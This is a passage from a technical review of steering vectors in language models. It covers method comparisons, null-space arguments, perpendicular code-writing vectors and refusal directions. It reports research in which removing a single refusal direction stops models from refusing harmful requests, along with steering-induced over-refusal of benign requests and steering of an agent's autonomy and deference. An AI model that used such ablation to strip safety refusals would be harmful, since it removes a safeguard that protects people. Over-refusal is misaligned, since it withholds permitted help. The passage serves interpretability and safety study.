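| Principal component of the differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Principal component of the activations | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The probe detected concepts as well as difference of means did, but scored less than half as high on steering. The same thing can happen in the two-dimensional case, where a direction can separate the texts well and still leave out much of what distinguishes them. Both principal components did badly at both tasks, perhaps because the versions tested made little use of the labels. One came from differences between randomly paired texts and the other from the positive texts alone.

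Simple prompting scored 0.894 for steering, far above every method in the table. The best steering vector, which Wu and colleagues trained for detection and steering together, scored 0.543.

The detection scores are less impressive than they look because a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. Also, GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training texts and the Gemma model under test wrote the negative ones, so every mean difference probably included the difference between the two models' writing styles.

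AxBench's ranking has only partly held up. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on concepts from the same source, again with Gemma 2 models. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote both texts in each pair in response to the same instruction, so the two no longer differ in authorship.

Optimised vectors did much better in the new test than in AxBench. In the 2-billion-parameter model, they raised the concept rating by 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.31 for difference of means. They also reduced relevance more (by 0.54 against 0.27) and fluency more (by 0.35 against 0.26). They gained at least 0.1 on a combined score of the same form as AxBench's, where the optimised vector scored only 0.001 at the same layer of the same model. The data and the training set-up both changed, so the cause of the improvement is unclear, but the AxBench result evidently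 does not apply to optimised vectors in general. Principal components and linear probes still gained less than 0.1 on the combined score.

Yang and colleagues found that methods that train the intervention balance effect and damage better than methods that compute a direction from activation statistics. Some trained methods now beat prompting on AxBench's score, but none does when a wider set of side effects is counted. Difference of means, however, keeps a relatively large share of its effect with only a few training examples.

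In AxBench's best-known result, Wu and colleagues found that difference of means steered better than the features of sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to break activations into thousands of candidate features without labels. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebutted this by matching features to concepts with labelled data and tuning the steering strength for each feature separately. The features then came close to AxBench's result for LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains few parameters, but remained below prompting. The features therefore ranked low in AxBench partly because of how the researchers chose them.

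Other choices can matter as much as the formula. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, extracted directions that separate correct programs from incorrect ones in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They expected that if most of the variation between the programs came from length or formatting, the principal component of the differences would capture that variation instead of correctness. They expected difference of means to keep the correctness signal but mix in everything else that differs on average.

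They used each direction to try to pick the correct program from four candidates. On average, difference of means did better than the principal component on both HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and BigCodeBench, whose tasks use external libraries. This was the only construction choice for which the same option did better on both benchmarks.

For example, the best place to read the activations differed between the two benchmarks. On BigCodeBench, difference of means picked the correct program 71% to 77% of the time with activations averaged over the whole program, but only 48% to 54% with the last token's activation. On HumanEval, the last token was better, at 65% to 75% compared with 50% to 64% for the average. Two researchers using difference of means on the same model can therefore get directions of very different quality.

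The choice of training programs accounted for 75% of the variation in accuracy on BigCodeBench, compared with 16% for all the choices about how to construct the direction. On HumanEval, the shares were 18% and 42%.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tried to remove confounds by making pairs of programs that differed only in a single bug. With BigCodeBench programs, the resulting directions separated new pairs of this kind 83% of the time, but they picked the correct program from the benchmark's own candidates only 20% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Difference of means and the principal component failed almost equally, so agreement between two methods is poor evidence that either has found the right direction. These experiments tested only how well the directions rank programs, and AxBench's results suggest that a direction that ranks well might still steer badly.

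### Different directions with similar effects

Some disagreements between methods seem to make little difference to behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath found this when comparing difference of means with principal components. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for four ways of building a vector, though only one of its three models responded strongly to steering.

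They studied whether a model mentions a cue that may have influenced its answer. They took multiple-choice questions from BBH, GPQA and MMLU and added a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as a Stanford professor's opinion. Models often choose the suggested option without mentioning the cue in their written reasoning, which makes the reasoning less useful to anyone monitoring the model. They tried to steer the model to acknowledge the cue, and used another language model to judge whether it had.

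The three models were Gemma-3 4B, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B. Nguyen and colleagues built four kinds of vector for each:

- The contrastive vector is the difference of means between the model's own responses that acknowledged the cue and those that didn't.
- The synthetic vector is also a difference of means, but it uses template responses in place of the model's own.
- The specific optimised vector makes responses that acknowledge the particular cue more likely.
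- The generic optimised vector makes the model more likely to resolve to consider the hints in the problem, without naming any cue.

They rescaled every vector to length 1 and used the same strength, 5, in the main comparison. This removes the differences in length that complicate Im and Li's results.

On GPQA questions with the Stanford cue, the two difference-of-means vectors had a cosine of 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B, 0.26 in Gemma-3 4B and −0.01 in Qwen-3.5 9B. The two optimised vectors were almost perpendicular to both of them in all three models, with absolute cosines of at most 0.04, but had cosines between 0.23 and 0.43 with each other.

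Despite these angles, all four vectors had similar effects on Gemma-3 12B. On MMLU, they raised the share of responses that acknowledged the cue by 0.24 to 0.28, from a baseline of 0.62. With the contrastive vector, the share of cue-following answers that didn't mention the cue also fell from 0.31 to 0.05. The model followed the cue about as often as before, so steering mainly changed whether it mentioned the cue.

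This is good evidence that several ways of building a vector can work, but weaker evidence that perpendicular vectors do the same thing. Nguyen and colleagues measured the cosines at layer 15 on GPQA, while the large gains come from layer 10 on MMLU. On GPQA, the contrastive vector's gain for this cue was only 0.06, with a margin of error of 0.09.

Their list of experiments doesn't include a random vector of the same length, which would also have been a useful comparison. The contrastive vector's gain on MMLU was 0.28 at strength 2.5, 0.26 at strength 5 and 0.28 at strength 7.5. If the gain came from adding more of a particular feature, it would normally grow with strength, unless it had already levelled off at 2.5. It's also possible that the vector disturbs the model in a general way that happens to make it mention cues more often.

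The smaller models provide even less evidence that the vectors are equivalent, because the average effect was near zero on every dataset in Gemma-3 4B, and on BBH and MMLU in Qwen-3.5 9B. But an average near zero can hide many changes in individual responses. With the Stanford cue on GPQA, for example, the contrastive vector made 13% of Gemma-3 4B's responses start acknowledging the cue and 11% stop.

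Steering also changed accuracy, which rose in some settings and fell in others. The largest drop, 0.07, was for Gemma-3 12B on MMLU, the setting where acknowledgement rose most. The share of repetitive or incoherent responses rose by 0.02 to 0.03 on average, and by 0.08 for one cue in Qwen-3.5 9B. Nguyen and colleagues report these side effects in detail mainly for the contrastive vectors, so similar gains in acknowledgement don't show that the four methods have similar side effects.

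They then tested whether contrastive vectors transfer to other cues and datasets. A vector from one cue usually worked about as well on another cue as the vector built for that cue. Across the three models, a transferred vector's effect had a correlation of 0.87 with that of the vector built for the test cue, but only 0.11 with its own effect on the cue it came from. The 0.87 is inflated because both effects were measured on the same questions. When they were measured on separate halves of the questions, the correlation fell to 0.41, partly because the smaller samples are noisier. The pattern across datasets was similar and more stable. A vector's effect therefore seems to depend more on the setting where it is applied than on the setting it came from.

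Cosine similarity was a poor predictor of which vectors would transfer between datasets. In Gemma-3 12B, the BBH and MMLU vectors had a cosine of only 0.04, yet the BBH vector raised acknowledgement on MMLU. In Qwen-3.5 9B, the vectors from the three datasets had cosines between 0.33 and 0.46, far above chance, but had almost no effect on BBH or MMLU.

In Gemma-3 12B, the BBH vector is applied at layer 3 and the MMLU vector at layer 10. The layers in between may transform the change made by the BBH vector into one that resembles the MMLU vector. The two vectors would then have a low cosine similarity even though they produce the same internal change. Measuring how steering at layer 3 alters the activations at layer 10 would test this explanation.

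## Can different directions have the same effect?

Nguyen and colleagues found nearly perpendicular vectors with similar effects in one model, but their experiment did not settle whether the vectors do the same thing. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that such cases should be expected in general, because most directions in activation space have no effect on a model's output, so adding them to a steering vector would not change what the model writes. Their algebra is correct, but their experiments support a much weaker claim. A 2024 experiment provides better evidence that very different vectors can change behaviour in the same way, and it suggests a different cause.

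### The null-space argument

Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Let o(h) be the list of logits when the activation at the chosen layer is h. For a small push αv, calculus gives

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

J is the Jacobian, a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each coordinate of the activation. Each entry is the rate at which that token's logit changes as that coordinate changes.

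Let z be a vector in the null space of J, so that Jz = 0. Then J(v + z) = Jv, so adding v + z changes each logit by the same amount as adding v, as far as the approximation holds. Suppose a model had three activation coordinates and its logits depended only on the first two. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) would have identical effects on the logits, although their cosine similarity is only 0.20.

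Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that the outputs can't determine a unique steering vector. The null space of J, which contains the directions that don't affect the logits, has d − r dimensions. Here d is the number of activation coordinates and r is the rank of J, the number of independent directions that do affect the logits. They put r at 57 for Llama-3.1-8B and 139 for Qwen2.5-3B, so for every dimension that affects the logits, about 71 don't in Llama and 14 don't in Qwen. More data would not help, because the outputs contain no information about directions that never affect them.

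This argument depends on J having a null space, which it may not have. J has far more rows than columns, since a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and an activation has a few thousand coordinates. Its rank can therefore be as high as d, the number of columns, in which case every direction has some effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge this and rely on the effective rank, which ignores directions whose response is below a small fraction of the strongest one. But even a weak response grows with the length of the vector, so an operator can't add unlimited amounts of such a direction.

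Venkatesh and Kurapath give a second argument, which doesn't need a null space. If we replace every activation h with Ah, for some invertible matrix A, and replace the next layer's weights W with WA⁻¹, the outputs stay the same and the steering vector v becomes Av. This change of coordinates means that the numbers in a steering vector have no meaning apart from the weights, but it doesn't produce a second vector that works in the same model. They acknowledge that nobody can exploit this symmetry without changing the weights.

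### One null space for every prompt

J depends on the activation, so it varies across prompts and tokens. A vector that has no effect on one prompt may have a large effect on another. Therefore, v and v + z are interchangeable in general only if z lies in the null space of J for every prompt.

Venkatesh and Kurapath state this condition, but their example assumes that every prompt depends on the same 139 dimensions of Qwen's activations. Their conclusion that more prompts don't help depends on this assumption. At the other extreme, if each prompt depended on 139 dimensions unrelated to those of the other prompts, 15 prompts would be enough to cover all 2,048 dimensions, and no direction would be invisible on all of them. Llama, with 57 dimensions per prompt out of 4,096, would need 72 prompts.

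Real models probably lie somewhere in between. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) supports the idea that a model's prediction for a single prompt depends on few dimensions. For one sentence, it computes matrices that describe how models of 3 to 70 billion parameters turn the input into a prediction, all of which have very low effective rank. This result doesn't show whether predictions for different prompts depend on the same dimensions.

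Other work suggests that prompts often don't depend on the same few dimensions in the same way. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) computed exact Jacobians from the middle layer to the last layer of four open models. They used eight token positions from each of 96 prompts, which included encyclopedia articles in six languages, computer code, poems and recipes. The average Jacobian did not resemble the individual ones, either in the strengths of its responses or in the directions to which it responded most. If every prompt depended on the same few dimensions in the same way, it should have resembled them. *Prompt Geometry* (2026) finds that a measure of distance built from the Jacobian varies appreciably even between two prompts that differ by one token.

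Ostrow and colleagues searched for directions whose effect on the last layer stays similar across contexts and token positions. On new text, the best ones were consistently more stable than random directions. So some directions have a stable effect in many contexts, but this doesn't show that there are directions with no effect in any context.

The estimates of 57 and 139 come from a covariance matrix computed over 200 prompts. The rank of this matrix is at most 199 for any model, because 200 points can't vary in more than 199 independent directions. The method would therefore classify at least 95% of Llama's dimensions and 90% of Qwen's as invisible even if J had full rank.

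A covariance matrix also measures the wrong thing, since it describes how much a quantity varies between prompts, whereas J describes how the outputs respond to a push. Ostrow and colleagues prove that variance and response can be completely unrelated. In their two-dimensional example, a direction that the model responds to strongly and consistently can carry almost none of the variance in the activations, or almost all of it.

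Finally, the reported sizes of the null space don't follow from the reported dimensions. Venkatesh and Kurapath say that it occupies 86% to 94% of activation space, but a rank of 139 out of 2,048 leaves 93%, and a rank of 57 out of 4,096 leaves 99%. Dividing both ranks by 1,000 gives the published figures. This mistake understates the null space, but it is another reason not to treat these figures as measurements of J.

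### What the experiments measured

Venkatesh and Kurapath took a difference-of-means vector v from 50 contrastive pairs, drew a random vector, and removed its component along v, leaving a vector perpendicular to v. They then compared text steered with v to text steered with the sum of v and the perpendicular vector. They didn't test vectors from the null space directly.

The later version of the paper covers formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in the two models. The two sets of scores mostly differed by a Cohen's d below 0.2, which researchers usually call negligible. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. An earlier version covers formality, politeness and humour. Its scores came from counting marker words and stylistic features in the texts, and its values of Cohen's d were between 0.07 and 0.12.

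There is good reason to doubt that v itself had a large effect on the scores, which makes these small differences less impressive. In the earlier version, Venkatesh and Kurapath also steered with the perpendicular vector alone, and it scored 96% to 101% as high as v. The abstract they submitted to the ICLR conference, *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, presents a similar range as evidence that the vectors are equivalent.

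But a vector in the null space should have no effect on its own, so the perpendicular vector's score doesn't support the argument. If that vector had no effect and still scored as high as v, then v had almost no effect either. If it did make the text more formal, it wasn't in the null space.

The formality scores may also have had little room to rise. At every strength tested in the earlier version, the two vectors' scores differed by at most about 0.02, which Venkatesh and Kurapath describe as less than 2.5%. Those two figures imply scores of roughly 0.9 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

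Other results in the earlier version fit poorly with equivalence. Venkatesh and Kurapath expected the scores under the two vectors to be highly correlated across prompts, but the correlations were between 0.02 and 0.41. Random sampling of the text may partly explain the low correlations. They also repeated the comparison with four kinds of prompt, including medical and legal topics and ethical dilemmas. All 24 values of Cohen's d were between 0.21 and 0.63, so none was small enough to meet their threshold of 0.2. Even on ordinary prompts, where the result should have matched the main test, the difference for formality in Qwen was 0.44, compared with 0.075 in the main test. The corresponding figure in the later version is about 0.7.

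The test on logits is the most informative, because it doesn't depend on a scoring rule. Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how far the logits moved when they added a perpendicular vector v⊥, as long as v, to the steering vector. They divided this by the distance between the logits under v and the logits under a random vector r of the same length:

R = ‖o(v) − o(v + v⊥)‖ / ‖o(v) − o(r)‖

Here o(v) is the logits when v is added. In the earlier version, R ranged from 0.49 to 0.90. Venkatesh and Kurapath take values below 1 as a sign that perpendicular vectors preserve the outputs better than random ones do.

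R would be below 1 for any perpendicular vector that affects the logits about as much as a typical direction does. The numerator compares two pushes that differ by v⊥, which is as long as v. The denominator compares two pushes that differ by v − r. Since r is random, it is nearly perpendicular to v, so v − r is about √2 times as long as v. If the logits respond about equally to every direction, R is about 1/√2, or 0.71. The six reported values average 0.70. If v⊥ had been in the null space, R would have been close to zero.

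We can also work backwards from R to the relative effect of the two vectors. If the effects of v and r on the logits are unrelated, their squared sizes add up in the denominator, so

R² = k² / (1 + k²)

where k is the effect of the perpendicular vector on the logits divided by the effect of v. For Llama, k is between about 0.6 and 0.9. For Qwen, it is between about 1.1 and 2.1, so the vector that was supposed to be invisible moved the logits at least as far as the steering vector did. The later version reports the distances themselves, and these also show the perpendicular vector moving Qwen's logits about as far as steering does.

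Adding the perpendicular vector left the most likely next token unchanged in 81% to 96% of cases. Judging whether this is strong agreement requires a comparison with the unsteered model. If v itself rarely changes the most likely token, adding a second vector of the same size will rarely change it either.

Venkatesh and Kurapath offer an explanation for why logits change while trait scores don't. They compare v to a steady wind and a random vector to turbulence, which may carry as much energy but doesn't push the text towards any trait. This is plausible, and random directions do tend to have little effect on judged behaviour. But it means that the random vector has an effect the trait score doesn't measure, which is a different claim from the one they set out to prove.

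Their comparison of difference of means with a principal component has a similar weakness. Where the cosine between the two vectors was −0.54, the second vector had a large component along −v and should usually have reduced any trait that v increased. The similar scores suggest that neither vector changed the trait much, especially since both AxBench and Im and Li found large differences between these two methods.

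Adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector often makes little difference to a coarse trait score. That may be enough for an operator who only wants more formal text, but the model's outputs may still differ.

Some later work treats the perpendicular part as important. *FishBack* (2026) uses the Jacobian to choose steering directions that disturb the rest of the output as little as possible. In ten layers across three models, these directions caused less unintended change than directions chosen with the last layer's measure of distance, though the difference was not statistically significant in Llama-3-8B. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) develops a theory in which the part of a steering vector perpendicular to the difference vector helps determine whether steering works. It proves that, under its assumptions, the two vectors alone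 don't determine whether the net effect is positive or negative. If that theory is right, the outputs can depend heavily on a component that Venkatesh and Kurapath expect to have little effect.

### More than 800 perpendicular vectors for writing code

Jacob G-W (2024), in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, started from a vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer ordinary requests with Python code. The vector had length 7 and was added to the model's 2,048-dimensional activations at layer 8. It came from an unsupervised search for vectors of a fixed length that cause the largest change in the activations at a later layer, without anyone specifying what the change should be.

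Jacob G-W then looked for other vectors that did the same thing:

1. Run the model on a prompt with the original vector added at layer 8, and record the activations at layer 16, averaged over the tokens.
2. Start with a new vector at layer 8 and use gradient descent to bring the layer-16 activations as close as possible to the recorded ones.
3. After every step of gradient descent, remove any part of the new vector that lies along the original or along a vector already found.
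4. Keep the result and repeat the procedure with one more vector to avoid.

The third step guarantees that all the vectors are perpendicular to one another. In 2,048 dimensions there can be at most 2,048 such vectors, and the procedure produced 1,558 before the remaining vectors shrank to zero.

With about the first 700 vectors, the model's next-token probabilities were almost the same as with the original vector. After that the match became erratic, although most vectors still produced code until the high 800s. Around the 1,030th, most of the remaining vectors no longer produced code. The effect also carried over to prompts that the procedure hadn't used.

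The vectors didn't have exactly the same effect. Most produced Python, but some produced other languages, and one late vector produced what looks like JavaScript. Still, switching from prose to code is a much larger change than a small difference in a formality score, so this experiment avoids the main weakness of the tests by Venkatesh and Kurapath.

The new vectors also needed a length of about 20, compared with 7 for the original. When Jacob G-W shortened some of them to 7, the model stopped writing code and answered as it would have without steering.

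### Could one true direction explain them all?

Perhaps there is a single direction for writing code, and each of the 800 vectors works because it contains a little of that direction. The vectors could still be perpendicular to one another if their other components cancelled the overlap. Bessel's inequality limits how much of the shared direction they could all contain.

Let u be the true direction, with length 1, and let v₁, …, vₙ be perpendicular to one another. Then

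cos²(u, v₁) + … + cos²(u, vₙ) ≤ 1

This follows from Pythagoras' theorem in many dimensions. The cosines are the coordinates of u along n perpendicular axes, so their squares add up to at most the squared length of u, which is 1. If all n vectors have the same cosine c with u, then nc² ≤ 1, so c is at most 1/√n.

At most 11 perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 0.3 with the same direction, and at most 100 can each have a cosine of 0.1. For 800 vectors, the largest cosine they can all have is about 0.035, an angle of 88 degrees. A random vector in 2,048 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.022 with any given direction, so the vectors that make the model write code would be hardly better aligned with u than random vectors.

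That has two odd consequences. A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 with u pushes the activation by only 0.7 along u. If that push makes the model write code, a vector of length 0.7 along u, a tenth of the length of the original vector, should be enough. About one random direction in 18 has a cosine above 0.035 with u, so about one in 18 random vectors of length 20 should also make the model answer in code, provided the rest of the vector has no effect.

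The strongest evidence against a single direction is Jacob G-W's finding that the average of the first 20 vectors didn't produce code at all. If the vectors worked because each had a component of 0.7 along u, their average would have the same component, while the parts they don't share would mostly cancel. The average should then work at least as well as any one of them.

The average seems to lose the effect because it is too short. The average of n perpendicular vectors of length 20 has a length of 20/√n, which is about 4.5 for n = 20. Multiplying the average by √n brings its length back to 20, and the model writes code again.

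| Vector added at layer 8 | Length | Push along u, if u explains the effect | Does the model write code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 800 | 20 | 0.7 | Yes |
| The same vector, shortened | 7 | 0.25 | No |
| Average of the first 2 | 14 | 0.7 | Sometimes |
| Average of the first 20 | 4.5 | 0.7 | No |
| Average of n vectors, multiplied by √n | 20 | 0.7√n | Yes |

The push along u is the same in three of the rows, but the results are different. Length predicts the results much better.

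The same test counts against the null-space explanation. Suppose the layers from 8 to 16 acted as one matrix J, and the 800 vectors differed only by components in its null space. Every vector would then produce the same change y at layer 16. The average would produce y too, because

J(v₁ + … + vₙ)/n = (y + … + y)/n = y

The failure of the unscaled averages is evidence that the intermediate layers respond nonlinearly to steering vectors of this length. The null-space argument relies on an approximation that holds for short vectors, and a vector of length 20 is evidently too long in this model.

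Length can't be the whole explanation either, since the original vector works at a length of 7 and the others don't. The model may be unusually sensitive to the original vector's direction, and the first search was designed to find such directions.

### Why there could be so many

Jacob G-W suggests that the model may represent common concepts redundantly. Coding, for example, has to combine with many other concepts, so a model might have several directions for it and use the one that interferes least with the rest of the activation. If so, common concepts should have more vectors than rare ones.

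Jacob G-W repeated the procedure with a vector that made the model answer as an alien species and one that made it pose mathematics and science problems. The outputs suggest that about 800 of the new vectors worked for these concepts as well, although far fewer reproduced the original vector's next-token probabilities. It would be a strange coincidence if the model had about 800 copies of both "write code" and "answer as an alien species", so the similar counts suggest that the limit comes from the model's layers or the search procedure, not from how the model stores any one concept.

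The vectors could also be unnatural inputs that happen to produce code, much as carefully chosen noise can make an image classifier detect an object that isn't there. Their great length fits this explanation, but Jacob G-W never penalised length, so shorter vectors with the same effect may exist. That the vectors work on new prompts is only weak evidence against it, since such noise can also carry over from one image to another. A better test would be to check whether the model's activations contain these vectors when it writes code without steering. If they don't, the vectors can control the model but are little evidence of how it normally represents code.

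Alternatively, the effects may become similar through the text the model writes. A vector might only raise the probability of one token that is common in programs, such as "class" or "import", and there may well be hundreds of such tokens. Once the model has written one, it naturally continues with more code, whichever vector was used. This explanation is harder to reconcile with the matching activations at layer 16, and it doesn't obviously explain why the rescaled averages work.

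### Convergence in later layers

The most directly supported explanation is that the vectors differ at layer 8 but cause the same change by layer 16. This is expected on the training prompt, because the procedure trained the vectors to do it, but it also holds on a different prompt, a question about how to feed a cat. Different coding vectors produce layer 16 activations that have high cosine similarities with one another, though the similarities are lower for the last vectors found, which also produce code less reliably. Random vectors produce layer 16 activations with low cosine similarities.

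Perpendicular pushes can have the same effect. Suppose a later layer computes a² + b² from two coordinates of the activation. The pushes (3, 0) and (0, 3) both give 9, but their average, (1.5, 1.5), gives only 4.5. Multiplying the average by √2 brings the result back to 9. The averages of the coding vectors show the same pattern. The example doesn't involve a null space, because the layer responds to both coordinates.

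Real layers are much more complicated, but Qwen's do multiply functions of the activation together, so they could respond this way. Since (−3, 0) also gives 9 in the example, subtracting a coding vector might produce code just as adding it does, which would be easy to check. If there were a single true direction, subtracting the vector should push the model away from code.

Convergence also occurs with vectors built for practical steering. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained steering vectors to imitate a prompt's effect. For example, they instructed a model to be sycophantic and recorded its activations. They then removed the instruction and adjusted a vector at every layer until the steered activations were as close as possible to the recorded ones. Each vector has the same strength at every token in one version of the method, while in the other its strength depends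 on the token's activation.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the constant-strength and variable-strength versions learned vectors with low cosine similarity, even at layers where both reproduced the prompted activations well. Both sets of vectors also clearly had large effects on behaviour, whereas there is some doubt about whether the vectors worked in Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments. Heyman and Vandeputte tested three traits, including sycophancy, and adjusted the strengths until the steered text was as coherent as the prompted text. The average trait score was 95.8 out of 100 with constant strength, 92.5 with variable strength and 91.5 with the prompt itself.

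Heyman and Vandeputte attribute the low similarity to training the vectors at all layers together. Each layer adds its vector to the same running total, so one set of vectors can make a change early that another makes late. Suppose the full change is (1, 1). One set could add (1, 0) at layer 5 and (0, 1) at layer 6, while another does the reverse. The two sets' vectors would be perpendicular at each layer, but their totals after layer 6 would be the same, ignoring what the layers themselves compute from the added vectors. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore warn against reading a vector trained this way as a description of how prompting works at its layer.

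Different methods returned more similar vectors when each vector was trained at only one layer and had to produce the whole effect there. This suggests that some of the freedom in choosing a vector comes from spreading the effect over many layers. An operator who steers at a single layer may therefore have fewer equally good vectors to choose from than the all-layer results indicate.

Steering vectors that point in very different directions can still have much the same effect, even when they are meant to control different traits. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) built vectors to control five traits of an AI agent separately: autonomy, tool use, persistence, risk calibration and deference. No two vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.086, but steering with them mostly changed one shared behaviour, how readily the model acted on its own.

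Low cosine similarity between two steering vectors at the layer where they are added is weak evidence that their effects will differ. A more informative test is to add each vector separately and compare how the activations change several layers later. Even a close match would hold only for the prompts and strengths tested, because the layers in between can respond quite differently to a longer vector or to the same vector in another context.

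## How many dimensions does a concept take up?

Researchers have studied this question most closely for refusal, a chat model's habit of declining a request. Their answers range from one dimension to more than five, partly because they count different things. One direction may be enough to control a behaviour even if many others would work as well. The number needed and the number that would work can both differ from the number of directions along which the activations vary.

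### From one direction to steering dimensionality

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that a single direction controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Adding this direction made a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful ones. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later found regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal.

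Wang and colleagues turned the question into something measurable. They define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of dimensions, t, that controls it reliably. If S(k) is the success rate with a k-dimensional subspace, then

S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for k < t, and S(k) ≈ S(t) for k ≥ t

Control must improve, or at least not get worse, up to t dimensions and then level off, both when adding the directions and under directional ablation. A reply counts as a success only if it is also coherent, because a model that writes nonsense is also no longer refusing.

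They built subspaces of 1, 2, 3 and 5 dimensions from the activation differences of 200 contrastive pairs, using three methods. Their principal component analysis first subtracts the mean difference. Singular value decomposition is similar but skips that step. K-means sorts the differences into k clusters and uses each cluster's average, so with one cluster it returns the ordinary difference of means.

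The study covers two kinds of refusal in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For safety refusals, each pair contrasted a harmful request with a harmless one. For refusals in general contexts, both texts in a pair contained the same harmless request, followed by a refusal in one text and a compliant reply in the other.

One dimension was enough to steer safety refusals in both models. Adding more directions brought little improvement, although with 50 test requests per setting, a gain of a few percentage points would have been hard to detect. K-means and singular value decomposition found a direction that worked in both models. Principal component analysis found one in Qwen but not in Llama, perhaps because it subtracts the mean difference, which may itself be the direction that matters.

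Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that several distinct directions can control the same refusals. The evidence is weaker than the use of three methods suggests, because the leading singular vector is almost the same as the difference of means when the mean difference is large compared with the scatter around it. The success of principal component analysis in Qwen is therefore stronger evidence for their claim.

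Five dimensions did not capture refusal in general contexts. In Llama, control by adding K-means directions levelled off at about three dimensions, and directional ablation did not work in any setting. In Qwen, ablation changed the refusals but also made the text less coherent, possibly because the subspace carried more general abilities too. The subspace from safety refusals had little effect on general refusals in either model.

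The experiment shows only that these particular subspaces failed. A better-chosen subspace of the same size might have succeeded, so general refusal may not take up more than five dimensions. Also, the activations for safety refusals came from the end of the request, before the model had replied, while those for general refusals came from the end of a finished reply. Directions found at the end of a reply may represent text that contains a refusal and have little to do with the computation that leads to one.

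### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons other than safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) extracts separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal. Some involve harmful content, such as hate speech or help with crimes. Others involve requests that leave out necessary information, exceed the model's abilities or treat the model as a person. One covers harmless requests that sound dangerous. Each direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on 32 prompts of one kind and on 32 ordinary prompts.

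In Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT, the cosines between these directions ranged from 0.92, for hate speech and crime, to −0.06, for incomplete requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous. The directions formed two clusters, one for the seven kinds related to safety and content policy and one for the four related to missing information or the model's limits.

Sampling noise doesn't explain these differences. Directions from repeated samples of the same kind of prompt had average cosines of at least 0.95. Some of those samples must have overlapped, but a separate check used non-overlapping samples from a pool of about 20,000 prompts. Their directions had an average cosine of 0.96 with the direction from the whole pool.

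Joad and colleagues then steered along each direction and measured how often the model refused harmful requests and how often it refused benign ones. At the highest strength the eleven directions were nearly interchangeable, but only because Gemma refused almost everything. Weaker steering is more informative:

| Directions | Strength | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
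| Seven for safety and content policy | 30 | 95–99% | 56–82% |
| Four for missing information and model limits | 30 | 91–96% | 38–40% |
| Seven for safety and content policy | 60 | 99–100% | 96–100% |
| Four for missing information and model limits | 60 | 94–100% | 47–71% |

At a strength of 30, the safety directions cause many more unnecessary refusals than the other four, but doubling the strength of those four produces roughly the same results. The two clusters therefore seem to have a similar trade-off between refusing and over-refusing, and differ mainly in how much strength they need. Some caution about the absolute rates is warranted, because at a strength of 10, Gemma refused only 20% to 29% of benign requests, although the test set was built so that the unsteered model would refuse half of them.

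The directions do differ in the reasons the model gives for refusing. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along the direction for requests that treat it as a person, it cited its own limits in every refusal. Along the direction for incomplete requests, it called the request unclear in 76% of refusals, and along the safety directions, it cited harm in most. The pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen. For example, harm was the most common reason in both models along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person.

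The differences might have come from the prompts' topics instead of the kind of refusal. To test this, the researchers rewrote the prompts behind a safety direction as requests that exceed the model's abilities, keeping the topics the same. Steering Gemma along the new direction raised the number of refusals that cited the model's limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Of five other rewritings, three shifted only 4 to 7 replies towards the intended reason and two had no such effect. Topic is therefore unlikely to explain all of the differences, but it may still contribute.

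The published cosines also give a rough indication of why such different directions all cause refusals. Each of the eleven directions has a cosine between 0.57 and 0.96 with their average, so steering along any of them pushes the model a long way in a shared direction. Jacob G-W's 800 coding vectors could not overlap this much because they are perpendicular to each other. Some of the overlap among the refusal directions comes from the experimental design, since ten of the eleven were computed with the same pool of ordinary prompts.

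The shared direction is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The direction for harmless requests that sound dangerous has the lowest cosine with the average, yet at a strength of 30 it made Gemma refuse 65% of benign requests. The four directions for missing information and model limits all have higher cosines with the average but had much weaker effects.

Joad and colleagues attribute the similar effects to a core of sparse autoencoder features that all the kinds of refusal share, with each kind adding features of its own. They ranked features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. The eleven lists of the top 1,000 features had about 880 in common, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because lists that long probably include many features that have little to do with refusal. The steering results are better evidence. Steering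 with only the top ten features for each kind of refusal also increased refusals, while randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

Directional ablation had less uniform effects than steering. With the safety direction removed, Gemma still refused 34% to 45% of the prompts that lacked information or exceeded its limits. Adding the safety direction is enough to make the model refuse, but these refusals must depend partly on something else.

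### How one dimension can be enough when many directions work

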